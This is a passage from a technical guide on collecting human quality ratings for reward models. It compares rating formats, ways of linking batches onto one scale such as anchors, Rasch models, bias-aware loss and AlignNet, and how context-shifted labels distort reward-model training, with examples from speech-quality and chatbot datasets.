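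Single judgments work better when raters check for definite faults, but comparisons are better for matters of degree, such as the art experts' graded judgments of taste. This helps explain why single judgments agreed better than comparisons in Lian and colleagues' trial with videos, which apparently contradicts the result for paintings. Raters in that trial checked for definite faults, and comparing two videos that are both free of faults forces a choice with little basis. The trial also measured agreement on individual labels, whereas each painting's rank combined many comparisons.

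Bansal and colleagues compared ratings with pairwise choices for language-model answers. One group of 13 people rated single responses, and another group of 13 chose the better of two or marked them "equal". Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined the judgments of three of them. They then checked whether the ratings and the choices agreed on which response was better in 500 pairs.

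| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices gave the same answer | 40.6% |
| Only one of them called the pair equal | 45.0% |
| They favored opposite responses | 14.2% |

The paper's figure of about 60% disagreement therefore comes mostly from ties. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed in 34% of cases.

Much of this could be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between one person's choices and the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side called the pair equal. By the same rule, ratings and choices agreed 63.1% of the time. Each set combined three people's judgments, so the two should agree more often than one person does with a majority. The format therefore probably does matter, but far less than one would conclude from the headline figure. The researchers think people weigh qualities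 differently in the two tasks. In one example, raters choosing between two responses preferred the denser one, while those scoring responses singly marked it down for its density.

The format of the final evaluation also affected the results. Bansal and colleagues trained reward models on ratings and on choices, both made by GPT-3.5, and used each model to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses. When people compared the picks with responses from an older OpenAI model, training on ratings raised the win rate by 5.3 percentage points over a random pick, and training on choices raised it by 11.2. When people rated the responses one at a time, the gains were 5.0 points for ratings and 4.3 for choices. That last difference is too small to mean much, but training on choices had a large advantage only when people compared responses. A developer comparing training formats should use both kinds of evaluation.

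Earlier items can influence choices too. In *Specificity in contrast effects*, people first judged vocabulary definitions that suggested either severe or mild mental illness. They then saw pairs, each containing a definition and a handwriting sample, and chose the item more indicative of schizophrenia. Those who had seen the severe definitions typically chose the handwriting, presumably because the new definitions seemed mild by comparison. As with Mellers and Birnbaum's dots and circles, the risk is probably greatest when the two items differ in kind. For example, a rater who has just seen many bad refusals may be too generous to the next refusal when comparing it with a full answer.

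### What choices leave out

Pairwise choices have no zero point, so ten dangerous answers to a question about chest pain can produce the same choices as ten excellent ones. Pairwise choices within each prompt also don't put responses to different prompts on a common scale, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. Asking raters whether the better response is good enough to send to a user would add a rough zero point, but it would also bring back an absolute judgment that context can shift.

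Zhao and colleagues recover a scale by combining both kinds of data. They selected reference paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on and which covered different score levels. Comparisons determined each painting's position $q_i$ on a scale with arbitrary units, with the reference paintings held near their rated levels. A curve fitted to the reference paintings then turned positions into scores from 1 to 5:

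$$\hat s_i = 1+4\,\sigma(a\,q_i+b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry formula, and $a$ and $b$ scale and shift the positions to fit the ratings. Two statistical methods for turning comparisons into positions gave nearly the same scores. Without the reference paintings, the average gap between the methods rose from 0.157 to 0.282 points.

This approach uses each format for what it does best, but the scores still depend on context because the reference ratings come from the same batch as the other paintings. If a strong batch made all five experts half a point stricter, they would still agree with one another, but the final scores would be about half a point too low. Each category also had its own experts, so a 4 for a landscape means the same as a 4 for a figure painting only if the two groups were equally strict. Zhao and colleagues describe the result as an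 expert-agreed scale rather than a universal one.

The way a developer turns choices into scores can also make the scores depend on context. A common method scores each item by the share of its comparisons that it wins. If raters always pick the better item and every pair in the batch is compared once, that share is exactly the item's frequency value, which depends entirely on its rank. The item with a quality of 6 wins 83% of its comparisons in batch A and 17% in batch B, even though no rater's judgment has shifted.

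### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling gets more information out of each question by showing several items at once. It usually works like this:

1. The developer draws many random sets of four items, so that each item appears in several sets with different companions. For 1,000 items, 2,000 sets would show each item eight times on average.
2. For each set, the rater picks the best item and the worst one.
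3. The developer subtracts the number of times an item was picked as worst from the number of times it was picked as best, and divides by the number of times it appeared. Scores run from -1 to 1.

In best-worst scaling, picking the best and worst of four items settles five of the six pairs. If A is best and D is worst, only the order of B and C remains unknown. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) found that the method gave more reliable results for sentiment intensity than a rating scale with the same number of annotations.

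Reliable scores can still depend on the batch. In batch A, the item with a quality of 6 can appear with 20 different trios. It is the best of the four in 10 of those sets and never the worst, so it scores +0.5. In batch B, it is the worst in 10 sets and never the best, so it scores -0.5. The shift is half the scale, compared with a third of the scale for absolute ratings with equal weights. Real raters confuse items that are close in quality, so the size of the quality gaps also affects their scores, but rank still dominates. Drawing the sets of four from all the batches together solves the problem, because every item is then compared with others from the same pool.

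The method suits short texts that share one dimension, such as insults that differ in severity. It suits chatbot answers less well because four long answers take time to read and are hard to keep in mind. If the answers respond to different prompts, the rater also has to decide, for example, whether a good tax explanation is better than a good poem.

### Magnitude estimation

Magnitude estimation uses a scale with no upper limit. Psychologists have used it to measure judgments ranging from loudness to the seriousness of immoral acts. The developer picks one item as a standard and gives it a number, such as 10. Raters then score every other item in proportion to the standard. An item that seems three times as harmful gets a 30, and one that seems half as harmful gets a 5. In some versions, raters choose the number for the standard themselves.

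To combine raters, the developer divides each number by the same rater's number for the standard and averages the logarithms, so that one huge number doesn't dominate:

$$m_i=\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\ln\frac{x_{ij}}{x_{0j}}\right)$$

where $x_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s number for item $i$, $x_{0j}$ is the same rater's number for the standard, and $J$ is the number of raters. If one rater gives the standard 10 and an item 30, and another gives them 100 and 200, the ratios are 3 and 2, and the combined score is about 2.4. Some analysts divide by each rater's average number instead of the standard's. That is risky when raters see different batches, because it also removes any real difference in quality between the batches.

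If a scale has no highest score, raters can always give a higher score when they see something worse than they expected. On a five-point severity scale, an insult and a death threat might end up only two points apart because the scale also has to cover everything in between.

Context still affects open-ended numbers, as the misordered dot patterns in Mellers and Birnbaum's ratio estimates show. It is also doubtful that a 30 means three times as much as a 10. In *Category Scales*, magnitude estimates of electric shocks rose faster with the current than the scale values from the study's other experiments did. Rescaling magnitude estimates and ordinary ratings to the same endpoints is therefore not enough to justify merging them.

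### Matching the format to the purpose

No format gives a fine-grained ranking, a meaningful zero point and ratings that don't depend on context all at once, so the choice depends on how the developer will use the labels.

| Purpose | Suitable format | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rank responses to one prompt | Pairwise choices, with "equal" as an option | No zero point and no link between prompts |
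| Filter out answers that break a rule | Pass or fail on checkable criteria | A vague pass mark can move with the batch |
| Compare answers to different prompts | Single ratings with five to seven described levels | The whole scale can shift between batches |
| Get fine rankings and readable scores | Pairwise choices plus ratings of some reference items | Any shift in the reference ratings carries over to every score |
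| Order many short texts by one quality | Best-worst scaling, with sets drawn from the whole pool | Scores depend on which items are in the pool |
| Measure severity over a very wide range | Magnitude estimation with one shared standard | Context still matters, and the ratios may not be literal |
| Track a model over time | Pairwise choices against the same saved answers | Little information once the new model nearly always wins |

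## Putting separately collected batches on one scale

Long projects produce many batches, often with different raters for each. To merge them, a developer has to convert their scores to a common scale, which psychometricians call *linking*. The simplest model of the problem gives each batch its own offset and gain:

$$s_{ib}=a_b+g_b\,q_i+\text{noise}$$

The offset $a_b$ raises or lowers every score in batch $b$, and the gain $g_b$ stretches or compresses the differences between scores. The average score in the batch is then $a_b+g_b\bar q_b$, where $\bar q_b$ is the average quality.

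If two batches have no items in common, the scores can't show whether a higher average comes from better answers or more generous use of the scale. Extra ratings make the average more precise but don't separate the two causes. Knowles makes this point about two annotators who score different sentences. The one with the higher average may be more lenient, or may have received better translations, or both.

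### HelpSteer and HelpSteer2

Average helpfulness rose only from 2.79 in HelpSteer to 2.87 in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to the stronger models that wrote the newer responses. If the gain was 1 in both datasets, the 0.08-point increase is consistent with that explanation, but it is equally consistent with quality rising by 0.58 points while raters became half a point stricter, or with quality falling by 0.42 points while raters became half a point more generous.

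The small increase suggests that raters judged each answer against the rest of its dataset. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) took every response from one model with 43 billion parameters. HelpSteer2 used several newer models, the largest with 340 billion, and took 6% of its responses from people. The two sets of guidelines describe the five levels of helpfulness in almost the same words.

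But too much else changed for the averages to prove it. The average prompt shrank from 2,492 characters to 713, and 29% of the newer samples were conversations with several turns. Only about 200 people rated the first dataset, and they scored one response at a time. The standard deviation of helpfulness also rose from 0.98 to 1.27. A larger gain or more varied responses could explain that rise, but a change of offset alone can't.

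Both datasets are public, so anyone could investigate by having one group of raters score a few hundred responses from each in shuffled order.

### Standardized scores

A common correction is to subtract each rater's or batch's average and divide by the standard deviation:

$$z_{ib}=\frac{s_{ib}-\bar s_b}{\text{SD}_b}$$

*ELQA* (2022) standardized each rater's scores for answers to questions about English, because some raters might be more generous than others. The resulting numbers show how an answer compares with the others that the same rater saw, which was enough to compare three systems and two kinds of human post on the same questions. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) also standardized its translation scores.

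Standardizing assumes that every rater or batch has the same average and spread of true quality. Random assignment of items from one pool makes this roughly true for raters who score many items. But standardizing batches from successive model versions removes the difference in average quality that the developer wants to measure, because both batches average zero even if every answer improves by a point.

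Knowles illustrates the problem with four scores on a 100-point scale. A score of 50 has a $z$ of 0 when the four scores are 25, 50, 50 and 75, a $z$ of 0.39 when they are 0, 25, 50 and 75, and a $z$ of -0.39 when they are 25, 50, 75 and 100. In a simulation with real data, Knowles lowered the scores of the human translations before standardizing. Depending on how much Knowles lowered them, one machine translation system ranked significantly above or below another, although neither system's raw scores had changed.

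Standardizing can even increase a context effect. In the range-frequency example, the item of quality 6 scores 3.87 in batch A and 2.53 in batch B. Batch B has the higher average, so subtracting each batch's average widens the gap from 1.33 points to about 2. Mittag, Zadtootaghaj and colleagues (2021), in *Bias-Aware Loss for Training Image and Speech Quality Prediction Models*, warn of the same risk when datasets cover different ranges of quality.

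### Anchor items and straight lines

Shared items solve the identification problem because their quality is the same in both batches. Suppose anchor item $k$ scored $y_k$ in the old batch and scores $x_k$ in the new one. The developer fits a line

$$y_k\approx a+g\,x_k$$

and applies it to every score in the new batch. Ordinary least squares makes $g$ too small when the new scores are noisy. Dividing the standard deviation of the anchors' old scores by that of their new scores avoids most of this error if both sets are about equally noisy.

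A straight line converts scores between batches well when only the range has changed. Batches B and C differ only in their worst item, and the item with a quality of 6 scores 2.53 in B and 1.73 in C. A line through the anchors with qualities of 6 and 10 converts C scores to B scores for the four items between those anchors, with errors of at most 0.06 points. This agrees with Birnbaum and Rouvere's salary experiment, in which changing the endpoints mostly shifted and stretched the ratings.

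Linear linking fails for batches A and B, which have the same endpoints but different ranks in between. If the anchors have qualities of 0 and 10, they score 1 and 5 in both batches, so the fitted line has an offset of 0 and a gain of 1. The developer would conclude that the scales match, even though the two batches' ratings of the item with a quality of 6 still differ by 1.33 points.

Adding that item as a third anchor reveals the problem, but no straight line passes through all three anchors. The least-squares line from B to A misses the middle anchor by 0.87 points and the two end anchors by 0.54 and 0.33.

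A curve that always rises can pass through all three anchors. The simplest one joins them with straight segments, so a 1 in batch B stays a 1, a 2.53 becomes a 3.87, and a 5 stays a 5. If each remaining item's rank in the other batch is estimated from its neighbors, this curve converts the remaining scores in either direction with errors of at most about 0.12 points. The curve should always rise because the model predicts that context changes the spacing of the items but not their order. A more flexible curve needs more anchors, or it will follow the noise in their scores.

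According to Mittag and colleagues, speech researchers often use about 20% of the test conditions as anchors, spread over the whole range of quality. Researchers used to include speech with a standard, adjustable distortion in every test. Pieper and Voran (2024), in *AlignNet*, suggest that this practice fell out of use because the distortion sounds unlike the faults in current recordings. Anchor answers for chatbots can become outdated in the same way. If an old chatbot's worst answers were garbled and a new one's are fluent but false, raters may treat the two faults differently.

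### How anchors change the batch

Anchors are part of the context too. If the same anchors make up a fifth of the items in two large batches, the batches become more alike, and the gap between an item's frequency values in the two batches shrinks by about a fifth. For batches shaped like A and B, the gap would fall from 1.33 points to about 1.07.

An anchor outside a batch's own range has a larger effect. In batch C, an anchor with a quality of 0 would raise the rating of the item with a quality of 6 by about a point, just as the remembered terrible answer would. Such an anchor also leaves less of the scale for differences among the good answers, so only a few of the developer's anchors should be much worse than anything in the new batch.

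These changes don't invalidate the link if raters see the anchors and the new answers in the same sessions, because the same context then affects both. Separate calibration sessions are riskier. Knowles proposes them for translation raters but warns that people may use the scale differently when they return to normal work.

In 2022, the Conference on Machine Translation tried having each rater score a shared calibration set of up to 100 sentences in addition to their other work. Knowles and Lo found that people used the 100-point scale very differently even for identical sentences. One rater never scored below 52, and another gave only five different scores, all between 83 and 87. Some placed nearly all their scores near the tick marks on the slider. Standardizing can help when a rater uses only the upper part of the scale, but it can't spread out scores that cluster at a few values, because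 it shifts and stretches scores without changing the shape of their distribution.

Calibration takes up a smaller share of the work when each person rates more sentences. The median English–Chinese rater scored 3,600 sentences in addition to the calibration set of 100, so calibration was less than 3% of the work. For English–Japanese, the median was 800 additional sentences, and calibration was 11% of the work. Knowles and Lo leave open how small a useful calibration set can be.

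### Many-facet Rasch models

Psychometricians use many-facet Rasch models for exams in which different examiners grade different candidates. For batches of ratings, a version of the model is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score}=k)}{P(\text{score}=k-1)}=\theta_i-\alpha_j-\beta_b-\tau_k$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the item's quality, $\alpha_j$ the rater's severity, $\beta_b$ the severity of the scale in batch $b$, and $\tau_k$ the difficulty of getting from score $k-1$ to $k$. Fitting all the scores together separates strict raters from poor items if raters and items overlap enough.

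The model still has the identification problem. If two batches have no items in common, adding 1 to every $\theta_i$ in a batch and to its $\beta_b$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Developers sometimes drop $\beta_b$ and rely on shared raters instead. That assumes each rater is equally strict in both batches, which is false if there is a context effect. If a strong batch makes every rater stricter, the model will underestimate the quality of that batch's answers.

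With suitable anchors, however, the logarithmic scale has an advantage over linear linking, because a change in severity moves ratings most in the middle of the scale and very little at the ends, much like the frequency effect. As a rough illustration, if we treat an item's position on the scale as a probability, the item with a quality of 6 is at 72% in batch A and 38% in B, a difference of 1.4 in log-odds. Applying that same shift to the other items between the endpoints converts their scores to within about 0.2 points. We still can't estimate the shift from anchors that everyone scores 1 or 5.

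### Rating everything together

The most direct solution is to discard the old scores and rate all the items in one new batch. Cooper and Yamagishi did this for *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* with the 187 speech systems they later used in the zoom experiment.

Within each earlier test, the new system averages correlated with the original ones at 0.91 to 0.99, but the typical difference (root mean squared error) ranged from 0.09 to 0.77 points. The largest difference came from the 2018 Voice Conversion Challenge, where the correlation was 0.96. At that correlation, a straight line accounts for 92% of the variation between systems, so an offset and a gain could have removed most of the difference. Real batches may therefore often need simpler corrections than A and B do. Cooper and Yamagishi attribute the differences to context, but the new listeners were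 also native Japanese speakers rating English speech, which could have contributed.

A common scale doesn't make every comparison fair. The best system from the 2010 Blizzard Challenge scored 4.27 in the new test, while the best from 2016 scored 3.63. The researchers think the recordings used to build the systems caused the drop, since listeners like some voices more than others. Similarly, if a new chatbot answers harder questions, a common scale won't show how it would have done on the earlier questions.

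They also compared each system with the natural speech from its own year, after standardizing each listener's scores within each challenge. The gap between natural speech and the best system mostly narrowed over time. But the natural recordings from 2008 and 2009 got significantly different ratings even though the speaker was the same, apparently because the later ones were cleaner. Human-written answers would have the same weakness as a reference if a different person wrote them for each batch, so the same anchor items need to appear in every batch.

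Rating all the systems together also makes the ratings less precise. The combined test covered such a wide range of quality that differences among the best systems didn't show until the later zoom experiment. Any system that appears afterward also has to be rated in a new batch.

### Bias-aware loss

When datasets have no shared items, a prediction model can supply the missing link. The bias-aware loss by Mittag and colleagues estimates an offset and a gain for each dataset while the model trains:

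$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(y_i-(a_{d(i)}+g_{d(i)}\,\hat y_i)\bigr)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the human score, $\hat y_i$ the model's prediction on a common scale, and $d(i)$ the dataset that item $i$ belongs to. Training works like this:

1. Every dataset starts with an offset of 0 and a gain of 1, which gives ordinary regression.
2. Once the predictions correlate well enough with the human scores, the program fits a line from predictions to scores in each dataset.
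3. The next pass through the data uses these lines in the loss, so the model no longer pays a penalty for a dataset's offset or gain. The program then refits the lines after each pass.

Without a fixed point, the predictions can drift up or down while keeping their order. To prevent this, the developer can choose a *reference dataset* and hold its offset at 0 and its gain at 1.

The method assumes that the same features indicate the same quality in every dataset. If clips with similar noise score a point lower in one dataset than in another, the model can treat the difference as an offset. If the datasets have little in common, there are no similar items from which to estimate the offset. A batch of chatbot answers in an entirely new style could score higher because the answers are better or only because the raters were more generous, and the model might treat a real improvement as an offset.

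Mittag and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with known distortions. Ordinary regression reached a correlation of 0.95 when trained on undistorted scores and 0.77 when trained on distorted ones. The bias-aware loss raised the correlation with distorted training scores to 0.93. But all the files came from the same narrow range of noise levels, so the test didn't include the harder case in which batches with better quality are also rated more generously.

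The gains on real data were smaller. With one dataset held out at a time, the correlation improved on five of six speech datasets, by 0.01 to 0.05, and fell by 0.01 on the sixth. It improved by 0.01 to 0.03 on four of five image datasets and stayed the same on the fifth. In the speech test, the researchers also tuned the starting point for the correction separately for each dataset, an advantage ordinary regression didn't have, so part of the small improvement may come from that tuning.

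### AlignNet

AlignNet replaces the straight line with a learned curve. One network, with 1.2 million parameters, converts the audio to an intermediate score. A second network, with about 1,100 parameters, takes that score and a label for the dataset and predicts the score on that dataset's scale. The second network has to leave scores for the reference dataset unchanged. Because the conversion can be curved, AlignNet can in principle correct shifts in the middle of the scale that a line would miss.

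Pieper and Voran first train the audio network on the reference dataset alone, then train both networks on all the datasets. They give each dataset equal weight so that large ones don't dominate. They compared AlignNet with simpler methods on nine small speech datasets and four large ones. The table shows the correlation between predicted and human scores for held-out clips from all the datasets in each group.

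| Training method | Nine small datasets | Four large datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling the scores without correction | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Bias-aware loss | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Training on one dataset first, then pooling | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Training on one dataset first, then AlignNet | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Much of the gain came from training on one dataset first, without correcting the scales. AlignNet's curves added 0.03 on the small datasets and nothing visible on the large ones. The test conditions also favored AlignNet, because every test clip came from a dataset whose curve it had already learned.

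### Later tests in MOS-Bench

A reward model usually has to score answers from models that didn't exist when raters labeled its training data. In *MOS-Bench*, a closer test of that situation, Huang, Cooper and Toda (2024) trained speech-quality models on eight datasets with 113,194 clips in total and evaluated them on 17 test sets, most of them from listening tests outside the training data.

| Training data and method | Average rank correlation | Average squared error |
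|---|---|---|
| Best single dataset | 0.631 | 0.642 |
| All eight datasets, pooled without correction | 0.692 | 0.440 |
| All eight datasets, with AlignNet | 0.640 | 0.564 |

Plain pooling did better than AlignNet on both measures. The problem AlignNet addresses may not be severe in these eight datasets, but Huang and colleagues couldn't check this directly because the datasets share too few clips. Without shared items, a researcher can't measure the shift between scales or tell whether a correction removed it.

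Using AlignNet also requires choosing a curve for each new clip. Pieper and Voran use the reference dataset's curve for every clip, but their reference for the large datasets contained distorted phone and internet calls, a poor match for synthetic voices. Huang and colleagues instead found the most similar training clip and used its dataset's curve. For synthetic French speech, this method often selected datasets of distorted Chinese speech. A wrong curve adds error to the prediction, so the result is stronger evidence against this way of using AlignNet than against correcting scales in general.

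Squared error is also limited because the human scores in each test set depend on that test's context. A model that predicted quality on a perfectly common scale would still appear to make errors. Rank correlation within a test set avoids this problem but can't show whether the scales of different sets agree.

Pieper and Voran recommend a reference dataset with trustworthy scores and a wide range of quality. Mittag and colleagues recommend one that resembles the data the model will be used on. For chatbots these recommendations can conflict, since the newest answers are often the most relevant but cover a narrow range of quality. A practical compromise is to build a reference batch from recent answers and add deliberately weak ones.

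These tests all used speech or images. With text, Wang and colleagues combined their HelpSteer ratings with those from an earlier dataset, Open Assistant, without choosing a common scale. They trained one model with separate outputs for Open Assistant's "quality" and HelpSteer's "helpfulness", although they considered the two attributes similar. Separate outputs prevent conflicts between the two scales during training, but whoever uses the model still has to decide which output to trust.

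### Adding a new batch

Anchor items are the safest starting point for a new batch because they let a developer measure the shift instead of inferring it from a model. Suppose 40 raters will score 2,000 new answers, with three ratings per answer. Adding 320 answers from the reference batch, also with three ratings each, would make anchors about 14% of the items. The developer can take 64 anchors from each fifth of the scale, plus a few more near any score used as a threshold.

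Choosing anchors by their old scores can make the scale's gain seem to have changed when it hasn't. An answer with unusually high ratings probably got them partly by luck, so its next ratings will tend to be lower. If true quality and the noise in a single rating both have a standard deviation of 1, answers chosen because their three ratings averaged 1.5 points above the mean should average only about 1.1 points above it the next time. To avoid this error, the developer can select anchors by one of their three old ratings and link the batches using only the other two.

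If two anchor scores from the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, and 40 people also rated the anchors in the old batch, the design measures the average shift to within about 0.17 points and the shift in each fifth of the scale to within about 0.25 points, with 95% confidence. Using 30 anchors with 32 new ratings each would require the same number of new ratings but give much less precise estimates, because those anchors would have only 90 ratings in total from the old batch, and nobody can collect more in the old context.

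Raters should see the anchors unlabeled and mixed randomly among the new answers. The developer then sets aside a third of the anchors, fits the link on the rest, and chooses the simplest correction that fits.

| What the anchors show | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| All fifths shift by about the same amount | Add a constant |
| The shift grows or shrinks steadily along the scale | Fit a line |
| The middle shifts but the ends don't | Fit a rising curve |
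| Similar anchors move in different directions by more than chance explains | Rate a sample of both batches together |
| Most new answers score above the best anchors | Add stronger anchors and rate a sample of both batches together |

In the fourth case, raters may have started to value different qualities, and no conversion of the scores can correct that. A change in the guidelines, the scale or the type of prompt is also a reason to rate a sample of both batches together. A few hundred answers from each, in shuffled order, are usually enough to estimate a new link between their scores without repeating the whole project.

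The developer can first check the link on the anchors that were set aside, whose converted scores should match their old ones in every fifth of the scale. The developer can also pair answers to the same prompt, one from each batch, whose scores are equal after linking, and have raters who don't know the scores choose the better one. With 400 independent choices, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. If raters choose the newer answer 65% of the time, the link probably makes the new batch's scores too low.

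Each new batch should link directly to the reference batch where possible. If every batch links only to the one before it, the errors accumulate. With an independent error of 0.17 points in each link, the uncertainty after nine links is about half a point.

Future links also depend on good records. The developer should keep every raw score along with the item, rater, batch, date and position in the session, and save the version of the guidelines and the interface. It also helps to record which model wrote each answer and which items were anchors. Converted scores belong in a separate column with the formula that produced them, so that the developer can recalculate them later with a better link. Averages alone aren't enough. One training set in MOS-Bench came without individual listeners' scores, so Huang and colleagues couldn't calculate how much its listeners disagreed.

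## Training a reward model on shifted ratings

If a developer pools batches without linking them, the reward model has to fit every label as it stands. As with the two labels for the eczema answer, regression does best by predicting the average label of all answers with the same features:

$$r^*(x)=\sum_b P(b\mid x)\,s_b(x)$$

Here $s_b(x)$ is the average score that answers with features $x$ get in batch $b$, and $P(b\mid x)$ is the share of such answers that came from that batch. The harm from a context effect therefore depends on how well an answer's features predict its batch.

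Suppose first that the developer assigns answers to batches at random, so an answer's features don't indicate which batch it was in. If answers with a quality of 6 are rated equally often among answers like those in batch A and answers like those in batch B, they get labels of 3.87 and 2.53, and the model predicts the average, 3.20. Each label is 0.67 points from that average, but the differences cancel out over thousands of similar answers.

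With less data, this noise also compresses the model's scores, because a model that can't separate signal from noise makes smaller errors by predicting scores close to the overall average. If true differences between answers have a variance of 1 and context adds noise with a variance of 0.44 (the square of 0.67), the best prediction from a single label is 69% as far from the average as the label is.

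### A worse answer with a better label

Batches usually follow model versions or topics instead of chance. If a developer pools batches A and B, and the model can see an answer's quality but not its batch, it learns these labels in the middle of the scale:

| Quality | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | A | A | A and B | B | B |
| Score without context effects | 2.20 | 2.60 | 3.40 | 3.80 | 4.20 |
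| Average label | 2.60 | 3.13 | 3.20 | 3.07 | 3.60 |

As quality increases from 4 to 7, the score should rise by 1.2 points, but the average label falls slightly. A chatbot trained on this reward would have almost no incentive to improve from 4 to 7.

The result is worse if the model can recognize the batch. The answer of quality 6 in batch A is labeled 3.87, while the answer of quality 7 in batch B is labeled 3.07. Training on the pooled labels therefore teaches the model to score the worse answer 0.8 points higher. The labels reverse the order of five of the 46 pairs that combine an answer from A with one of different quality from B, always in favor of the answer from the weak batch.

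Suppose the old chatbot behind batch A wrote in bullet points and the new one behind batch B writes in paragraphs. For answers with a quality of 6, bullet points would then appear to add 1.33 points to the rating, as much as 3.3 units of real quality. Further training with this reward model would push the new chatbot back towards bullet points. More ratings from the same two batches would only reinforce the mistake. A test set from those batches wouldn't expose it either, because predicting the shift in ratings correctly lowers the test error.

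A shift that follows the topic may be harmless. If batch A held tax questions and batch B medical ones, the model could learn to link the shift to the topic. All answers to a prompt share its topic, so this wouldn't change their ranking. But the model could fit the labels equally well by linking the shift to something tax answers tend to have, such as many numbers, and that would change which answer to a given prompt gets the higher reward. A developer can check for this by having people choose between answers to the same prompt that differ in the suspect feature, then comparing their choices with the model's rewards.

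### How the reward is used

Many developers use a reward model to pick the best of several answers to one prompt. A distortion that preserves the order of those answers doesn't change the pick by itself, but it can make the model pick the wrong answer more often if it narrows the gaps between training labels while the model's errors stay the same size. Suppose two answers should differ by 0.4 points and each prediction has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The model then picks the better answer 83% of the time. If the distortion halves the gap, that falls to 68%.

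In reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. An offset that depends only on the prompt cancels, but a gain $g$ doesn't, because multiplying every reward by $g$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $g$. With $\beta=0.5$, a one-point advantage multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by 7.4. Half the gain reduces that factor to 2.7, and twice the gain raises it to 55. If raters stretched the scale in one batch, the chatbot will therefore drift further on prompts like those in that batch.

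Under the frequency effect, the same improvement in quality raises a rating by different amounts at different points on the scale. In batch A, where most answers are poor, a reward model trained on the labels increases its score least for improvements near the top of the scale, which is where training should move the chatbot's answers.

A widely used training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), removes part of the problem. For each prompt, it generates several answers and standardizes their rewards:

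$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\bar r}{\text{SD}(r)+\eta}$$

The tiny constant $\eta$ prevents division by zero. Ignoring $\eta$, any offset or gain shared by all the rewards for a prompt cancels, but a nonlinear distortion doesn't. The method also discards real information, since rewards of 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 produce the same training signal as rewards of 1, 3 and 5.

Thresholds lack this protection. A filter that keeps answers scoring at least 3.5 would keep the quality-6 answer from batch A and reject the quality-7 answer from batch B.

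When a model is trained on a sum of rewards, stretching the scale of one reward can change which outputs training favors. The *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a speech model trained on such a sum. Its developers convert a predicted mean opinion score from a 1-to-5 scale to a 0-to-1 scale, then combine it with rewards for getting the words right and matching the target voice. Suppose the weights are equal, and a change in the voice raises predicted quality by 0.4 points (0.1 after conversion) but lowers the reward for correct words by 0.15. The total falls by 0.05, so training discourages the change. If the quality predictor had learned from a listening test that doubled the differences between scores, the total would rise by 0.05, and training would favor the change despite the additional wrong words.

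*FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) avoids this problem by randomly assigning each prompt to one of the rewards, so that all answers to a prompt are compared on a single scale.

### The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024

Speech research has the closest direct test of a model that learns from ratings in one context and must predict them in another. In the VoiceMOS Challenge, teams compete to predict listeners' ratings. One track of the 2024 edition used new ratings from Cooper and Yamagishi's zoom experiment. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes the setup and results.

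The main test consisted of 1,000 clips from the 46 systems in the top 25%. The organizers gave teams no ratings from the narrower tests for training, only instructions for obtaining the original ratings from the test of all 187 systems. The ratings from the narrower tests were already public, so the organizers didn't tell the teams where the test scores came from.

The table shows how well several predictors matched each system's new average score. The figures for UTMOS and for the original human ratings come from *The T05 System for the VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (Baba, Nakata and colleagues, 2024).

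| Predictor | Squared error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, trained on the original ratings | 0.998 | 0.745 |
| UTMOS, a popular public predictor | 0.690 | 0.615 |
| The original human ratings themselves | 0.413 | 0.679 |
| Entry by team T05 | 0.073 | 0.940 |
| Entry by team T06 | 0.047 | 0.943 |

The baseline was a pretrained speech model with one added layer. Huang (2025) reports in *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* that the best baseline in the 2022 challenge had an error of 0.148 and a rank correlation of 0.921. The training and test ratings in that challenge came from the same listening test. Some of the drop in correlation was inevitable, because systems of similar quality are harder to rank.

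The change of context can't explain the whole error of 0.998. A model that reproduced the original ratings perfectly would have had an error of 0.413, so the baseline must have made considerable errors on the original scale. The new ratings also came from different people, so context may not explain all of the 0.413 either.

### How much of the error was an offset

Baba and colleagues, who built the T05 entry, ran the most informative experiment on this question. They trained one model on several sets of ratings and gave it a label showing which listening test each rating came from. When predicting, they could get a score from it on any test's scale.

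Switching from the label of the original 187-system test to that of a test limited to roughly the better half of those systems cut the squared error from 0.465 to 0.044, while the rank correlation stayed at 0.92. The label enters the model's final layer as a single number, so switching it should only add a constant to every score. That constant removed about 91% of the squared error, which corresponds to an offset between 0.65 and 0.68 points.

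The baseline's error can't be split as exactly, but its correlation of 0.750 with the new scores (an ordinary correlation, not a rank correlation) gives a limit. After the best straight-line correction, the remaining error is $\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the new system scores and $\rho$ the correlation. The model by Baba and colleagues had an error of 0.044 and a correlation of 0.923, so

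$$\sigma^2\le\frac{0.044}{1-0.923^2}\approx 0.297,\qquad 0.297\times(1-0.750^2)\approx 0.130$$

Adjusting the baseline's predictions by an offset and a gain would therefore have removed at least 87% of its error. If the predictions were no more spread out than the new scores, an offset alone would have removed at least 70%. The predictions were probably too high, since most systems got lower ratings in the narrower test.

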